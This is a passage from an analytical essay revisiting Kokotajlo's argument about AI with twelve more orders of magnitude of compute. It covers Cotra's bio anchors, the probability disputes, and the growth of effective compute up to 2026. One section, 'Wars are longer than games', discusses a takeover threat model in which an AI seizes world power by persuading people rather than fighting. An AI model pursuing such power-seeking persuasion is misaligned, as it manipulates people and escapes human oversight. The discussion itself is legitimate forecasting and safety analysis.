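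A third of the original six billion tokens is two billion, or two million calls at 1,000 tokens each. Kokotajlo allowed each of his bureaucracies 50 times as many calls. The team's structure came from a short prompt rather than 50,000 generations of selection. So selection, the part of Amp that takes the most compute, was unnecessary for a project of this size once the underlying model was good enough.

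These projects support Shah's point about details. In the first project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk or processing power. Nobody could have predicted all these problems in 2021 by reasoning alone. But the engineers solved each one by fairly ordinary means, such as giving every agent its own virtual machine. Hidden difficulties are therefore a reason to expect delay, but not failure unless some of them can't be solved by this kind of work.

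The teams have limits too. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle to work together as long-lived equals with their own goals. Amp is a hierarchy of functions that call other functions, so it mostly needs agents to use one another as tools. An economy of agents from different owners would need them to deal with each other as equals.

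Skunkworks has a looser parallel. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three working electronic devices among the things the new model designed from scratch before its release. A general model did this engineering, whereas Kokotajlo had imagined an enormous search through simulated designs. Crystal Nights has had no comparable trial, and could not have had one at full scale, because it needs almost all of its 10^35 FLOP.

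### Wars are longer than games

A commenter on *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* raised a more specific objection to OmegaStar. The commenter asked what a system would need to seize power over the world, which is a different test from transforming the economy and probably a harder one. A game takes thousands of steps to win, while a war or a comparable project takes billions. There is also far more to see and hear at each step in the real world than in StarCraft. The commenter thought that each difference adds a few OOMs to the training OmegaStar needs, and that the corrected total would be closer to Cotra's estimates.

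Kokotajlo thought that a system trained on thousands of different games would develop most of the ability to plan further ahead as a by-product. He also thought it wouldn't have to control robots, because it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and chief executives do, and that takes fewer steps than fighting a war alone. The commenter thought the claims about robots and persuasion supported Kokotajlo's case more than the claim about planning did. Even so, the commenter thought the case was strong for "something crazy happening by 2030" and weaker for an AI takeover by then.

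Whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones is again Cotra's question about horizon length, which Kokotajlo and Shah had discussed in January 2021. Kokotajlo suggested that a model could do most of its training on quick tasks, such as predicting the next word, and a smaller amount on plans that last for days. Shah agreed and said this possibility was an important reason for the weight he gave to short horizons. Developers have since trained their leading models in roughly this way, first on prediction and then on longer tasks. They started with internet text, which Kokotajlo had added to OmegaStar as an extra, rather than with thousands of games.

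The results favour Kokotajlo on this point. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported in July that AI systems were completing programming tasks that take a person a week. The finding came from MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of the largest software project that AI can finish on its own. The same issue reported that an Anthropic model completed robot tasks 20 times faster than an earlier human record, and credited the gain to scaling up a general-purpose model. That weakens the assumption that a system needs a separate, much more expensive kind of training to learn about the physical world.

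The length of these tasks is different from Cotra's horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in the time it takes a person, for a model to succeed at it half the time. Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training. If a model trained on quick feedback can complete a week's work, that is evidence that the skill carries over to longer tasks, and so that the long horizons in Cotra's table may be unnecessary.

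Programming and formal proof are favourable cases, however. The agents on the Fermat team wrote only about two million tokens each on average, although their total of about two billion sounds like the commenter's billions of steps. They could also check each piece in Lean long before the whole proof was finished. No such check exists for founding a company or running a long experiment, so the commenter's objection is stronger there.

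### Gopher and mathematics

Joe Carlsmith raised a different doubt in late 2021, after DeepMind published results for Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Larger models did better at most kinds of task, but the gains were much smaller in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. On a few tests, including high school mathematics, Gopher scored below smaller models. DeepMind concluded that for some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning it was "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". Carlsmith noted that other results suggested otherwise.

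This was a fair challenge, because Kokotajlo's argument rests on extending trends and this trend hardly rose. But the trend covered only a small increase in model size. Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3, while Kokotajlo's GPT-7 would have several hundred thousand times as many as either.

Five years later, models descended from that line of work have written a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They started from an existing human proof, but Anthropic says its November model also solved two open problems in black hole physics. Language models are clearly no longer bad at mathematical reasoning. But DeepMind's sentence was about scale alone, and scale was not the only thing that improved these models.

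Carlsmith thought it mattered more whether a model with superb test scores could also plan and act in the world, and Kokotajlo came to agree. They disagreed about the answer, though both expected language models to keep improving for at least the next few OOMs.

### More compute or better ideas

Question Two is about the methods of 2020. The systems of 2026 use newer ones, including training that rewards a language model for reasoning its way to a correct answer, so their success can't settle the question directly. These systems also use far less than 10^35 FLOP.

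Cotra's model treats a new idea as equivalent to a certain amount of extra compute. If better methods have made training a thousand times more efficient, then a run of 10^26 FLOP today achieves what 10^29 would have achieved with 2020's methods. On this assumption, recent successes count in Kokotajlo's favour, because they happened well below his limit. But more compute may not be able to replace some ideas. If a larger GPT-3 would never have learned to reason through a long proof, even at 10^35 FLOP, then the recent successes came from the new ideas, and Shah and Carlsmith could have been right about 2020's methods.

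David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, gave a reason not to separate the two so sharply in a 2021 comment on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. He wrote that the best use of so much compute would probably be an automated search for better learning algorithms, and that making networks bigger was less productive. He put only about a 15% chance on existing techniques being close to perfect. Rewarding a language model for correct answers is a fairly obvious thing to try, and researchers in the Compute Fairy's world would quite likely have found it.

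A cleaner test would be to train a model with GPT-3's exact recipe and as much compute as the largest recent models used, then see how close it comes to today's models in ability. No company has much reason to pay for that, and it would cover only about three of the twelve OOMs.

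## Does "12 is enough" mean "soon"? The probability dispute and the record since 2021

A reader could believe that all five systems would work and still expect TAI to be far off, since nobody is about to get a trillion times more compute. Shimi, Collman and Perret made this their main objection in *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*. They thought the essay bears on timelines only if people could get 12 more OOMs soon, which Kokotajlo had not argued. They looked quickly, as they admitted, through Cotra's report for such an argument, and most of the hardware gains seemed to depend on technologies that didn't work yet. So the case for short timelines needed hardware breakthroughs, although Kokotajlo had designed it to need none in software. He had also given his imaginary world 12 OOMs more memory and bandwidth, and bandwidth improves much more slowly than computing speed. The reviewers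 thought the essay might lengthen some people's timelines, if the most convincing routes to TAI need compute that nobody will have soon.

### Why 12 OOMs bear on 6

Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect 12 more OOMs of compute, "or anywhere close, anytime soon". Someone who decides that TAI probably needs no more than 12 OOMs must move probability from larger amounts to smaller ones, and some of it goes to 6 OOMs or fewer, which the world might reach soon.

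One reviewer admitted to misreading the essay on this point but still wasn't satisfied. The reviewer asked why showing how to make something for 10^12 dollars should make anyone think it more likely that 10^6 dollars would be enough.

Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you hear that a town is building a bridge, and your guesses for the steel it needs run from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You would spread the probability you had given to the huge amounts over everything that remains, including 10^2, rather than move it all to 10^4 and 10^5 tons. If each power of ten started out equally likely, ruling out the top four doubles the chance of each of the others.

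Kokotajlo granted that real evidence is rarely so clean. The arithmetic for Crystal Nights, for example, suggests that a version with only 6 extra OOMs would fail. His choice of 12 might make readers suspect that he had no case for 6. He later told nostalgebraist that he had been careful to aim at +12 instead of +6 because he was uneasy about publishing such designs at all. That explanation answers the suspicion, but the choice also meant that readers never saw his designs for the range that matters most to short timelines.

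### Two coins

A commenter on the review gave an example in which redistributing probability in proportion gives the wrong answer. A player tosses two fair coins and scores 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. The player then sees that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Sharing out its 25% in proportion would give 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2. But the second coin doesn't affect the first, so a score of 1 stays at 50%, and the whole 25% goes to a score of 2, raising it to 50%.

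The commenter thought something similar might be true of TAI. They roughly guessed that 80% of their probability for TAI within 4 OOMs came from powerful combinations of effects that nobody had thought of, and 20% from straightforward scaling. Kokotajlo's designs are evidence only about straightforward scaling. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability of TAI within 4 OOMs, then moves from 50% to 80% on Question Two. Kokotajlo's proportional method multiplies the 10% by 1.6, which gives 16%. If only the straightforward scaling part grows by that factor, the result is 8% + 1.6 × 2%, or about 11%.

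Kokotajlo pointed out that seeing heads on the second coin also rules out half the ways to score 1. The two coins have four equally likely outcomes, and the evidence removes two, leaving the other two equally likely. So the method works if the player applies it to the four outcomes instead of the three scores. The method would mislead about TAI only if his essay also counted against some of the ways TAI could arrive within 6 OOMs.

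Kokotajlo could see how evidence for scaling might raise the probability of TAI at 7 to 12 extra OOMs of compute without raising it for 6 or fewer. TAI within 6 OOMs might depend on new ideas, while TAI at 7 to 12 might depend on current methods continuing to scale. He said this view made "a fair amount of sense", but he thought current methods might reach TAI at any point from +1 OOM upwards. He could have written similar essays for +9 and +6, each somewhat less plausible than the last. He thought someone who gives TAI an 80% chance by +12 should give it at least 50% by +9 and perhaps 25% by +6.

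Kokotajlo and the commenter ended up closer together. The commenter's probability for the low range had in fact risen very slightly, and the commenter thought the right increase was somewhere between zero and the proportional amount. Kokotajlo conceded that people know something about how the evidence bears on each amount of compute, so they can't assume that it affects all of them equally. He also agreed that his essay had not shown how to divide the probability below +12. The commenter was right about the general rule. Kokotajlo's calculation that moved the median from 2050 to 2040 used proportional scaling, which is a reasonable default but needs to be justified separately.

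### A distribution without a cliff

Kokotajlo defended his view by arguing that the alternative looks implausible. He drew the distribution of somebody who answers 80% to Question Two but doesn't want to believe in short timelines, and so puts only 20% on 6 OOMs or fewer. That person must put 60% on the range from +7 to +12, an average of 10% for each OOM. That leaves 20% for everything above +12, so the curve must drop steeply just after its peak. He asked how anyone in 2021 could know enough about AI to think 11 OOMs so much more likely than 13.

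The reviewer tried to defend the drop by arguing that if 12 OOMs fail, TAI must be hard in some fundamental way, so a thirteenth would hardly help. The reviewer found this reasoning a little weird and wasn't sure it was right. By the same reasoning, if 9 OOMs fail, a tenth should be less likely to help too. Applying it at every step puts more probability on small amounts of compute, which is what Kokotajlo wanted.

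Kokotajlo thought the first 6 OOMs should get about as much probability as the next 6, or roughly 40% each. His argument against sharp peaks makes it hard to justify much less than 20% for the first 6, but it doesn't justify going as high as 40%.

Joe Carlsmith's estimates fall in between. He put 65% on +12 OOMs being enough, and 25% on +6, for AI that has advanced skills, can plan and understands its own situation. Kokotajlo modified Cotra's curve to fit these numbers, and the result was fairly smooth. It puts 40% between +7 and +12 and 35% above that, including 10% on even 50 more OOMs not being enough. Kokotajlo agreed that someone with a lower answer to Question Two can give +6 a low probability. Carlsmith gave about a 20% chance of such AI by 2030, while Kokotajlo gave 50%. Kokotajlo thought this gap made little difference to what people should do, but Carlsmith thought it might well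 matter.

### How fast the OOMs go by

Even if 12 OOMs would be enough, the date depends on how fast compute grows, as AI safety researcher Abram Demski pointed out in the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing by about an OOM a year, but that trend had recently stalled. At that rate, 12 OOMs would take 12 years. If growth returned to the older rate of one OOM every six or seven years, they would take about 75. Demski couldn't see how Kokotajlo's conclusion could be independent of which rate was right.

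Kokotajlo called the trend irrelevant to his essay, which was about how many OOMs TAI needs, not how quickly people will get them. He mostly deferred to Cotra on speed. By his description, her forecast has cheaper compute and better algorithms each halving the cost of a given result about every 2.5 years, while higher spending provides a one-time gain of up to 5 OOMs. Over thirty years, the two halving trends together give a little over 7 OOMs, and the full 5 from spending brings the total to about 12 by 2050.

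Kokotajlo was quite confident that TAI would come by 2030 if 6 more OOMs of compute were enough to build it with the ideas of 2020, and he thought the same was probably true for 8. Compute would have to grow fourfold a year to increase by 6 OOMs in ten years.

Effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, seems to have grown much faster than Cotra forecast. Scott Alexander reviewed her forecast in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of past forecasts with Epoch AI data. Cotra's figures implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, which matches Cotra's figure for effective compute only by coincidence. She was close on spending and on the price of compute, but she didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Her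 biggest error was expecting algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was 3.0.

Alexander traced the error to one study of image recognition. Researchers had found that matching AlexNet, a famous 2012 system, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years for TAI, because large groups of researchers had worked directly on that narrow task and nobody could do the same for TAI. Later work found that measured progress can differ by an OOM between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Her adjustment was the smaller part of the mistake, because a halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year, which would still have been far too low.

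Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth multiply effective compute by about 1.5 million, or 6.2 OOMs. Cotra's rate would have given 3.3 OOMs. At the faster rate, effective compute reaches +12 OOMs, the median of Cotra's own distribution, around 2032. So a person could accept her 50% answer to Question Two, reject everything Kokotajlo wrote about the five systems, and still have short timelines. Kokotajlo had picked the requirements distribution as the largest disagreement, but the rate of algorithmic progress, which Demski had asked about, turned out to matter at least as much.

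The faster growth also changes what the argument over smoothness implies. In 2021 the sharply peaked distribution, which Kokotajlo thought silly, was a way to resist short timelines, but by the end of 2026 it makes them more likely. On this accounting, the first 6 OOMs have already gone by, and the economy is not doubling every two and a half years. It is a little hasty to conclude that 6 were not enough, because businesses take time to adopt new systems. But if they were not, Kokotajlo's even split gives a 67% chance that the next 6 will be enough (40 points out of the remaining 60), and the peaked distribution gives 75% (60 out of 80).

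### How solid is the 2032 date?

Algorithms may have improved even faster than Alexander's figures imply. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

The table assumes that each rate stays constant from 2020. The last row combines the sixfold estimate with Epoch AI's figure for physical compute.

| Growth in effective compute per year | OOMs gained in six years | +12 OOMs reached |
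|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 3.3 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 6.2 | 2032 |
| 21.6-fold (with sixfold algorithmic progress) | 8.0 | 2029 |

This kind of extrapolation assumes that growth won't slow. In the first row, Cotra's rate gives 2042 on that assumption, but her median was about 2050 because she expected growth to slow. The faster rates could slow too. Another six years of 3.6-fold annual growth would multiply physical compute by about 2,200. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, scaling up a billion-dollar training run by that much would bring its cost to about $400 billion.

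Alexander's claim that improvement since 2020 has come from compute, by which he meant giant data centres, looks too strong. By his own figures, better algorithms contributed almost half of the OOMs, and the sixfold estimate puts their share above half.

It is also unclear how well algorithmic gains convert into OOMs. If measured progress depends so heavily on the task, the total does too, and nobody has measured it on the task of transforming the economy. Some new ideas may have no equivalent in compute. Effective training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while answering a question. Alexander noted that since about 2024 models have gained a good deal from thinking for longer, but he doubted that this gain was large enough to explain Cotra's error.

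A more elaborate model gives a similar date. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended bio anchors to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median for roughly human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030. This agreement is only modest support, because the rerun uses the same growth figures.

Alexander thinks Cotra's method was sound and that one bad parameter spoiled the result. A commenter on his article suggested instead that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The commenter didn't accuse her of deceiving anyone and didn't know which explanation was closer to the truth. There is little evidence either way, though Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic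 progress than on any other part of the model.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, had found a more technical fault a couple of years after the report. Cotra used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and the price of compute. This made the model's forecast overconfident, and it put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the median forecast Alexander found in 2026.

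Alexander's treatment of horizon length is weaker. He treats METR's measurements of task length as ruling out Cotra's case where feedback within seconds is enough, but task length is not the same as her horizon length. Her short-horizon anchor also has a median of 10^31 FLOP, about 8 OOMs above GPT-3. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach that only around 2028, so it is too early to say that this anchor has failed.

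### Forecasts in 2026

By 2022, Cotra had brought her own forecast forward to 2040, and Alexander thinks it is probably earlier now. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that most dates under discussion in early 2026 fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that people with later dates expected the current approach to AI to fail eventually. Those later dates raise Question Two again, because somebody who expects powerful AI only after the 2040s has to think either that 12 OOMs won't be enough or that growth in effective compute will soon slow sharply.

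Growth could also speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, guessed that this would start in earnest once AI could handle tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. Alexander warned that the threshold might look quite different on METR's measure, which then put models at close to one day. He thought AI's work on improving AI had barely had any effect yet. Kokotajlo's 2021 argument didn't depend on AI speeding up its own development. If that effect becomes large, extending the growth rates of 2020 to 2025 will give dates that are too late.

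Slow adoption, by contrast, would delay TAI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. If they are right, AI training could pass +12 OOMs in the early 2030s and produce systems as capable as Kokotajlo imagined, but the economic growth that Cotra's definition of TAI requires could still be a long way off.
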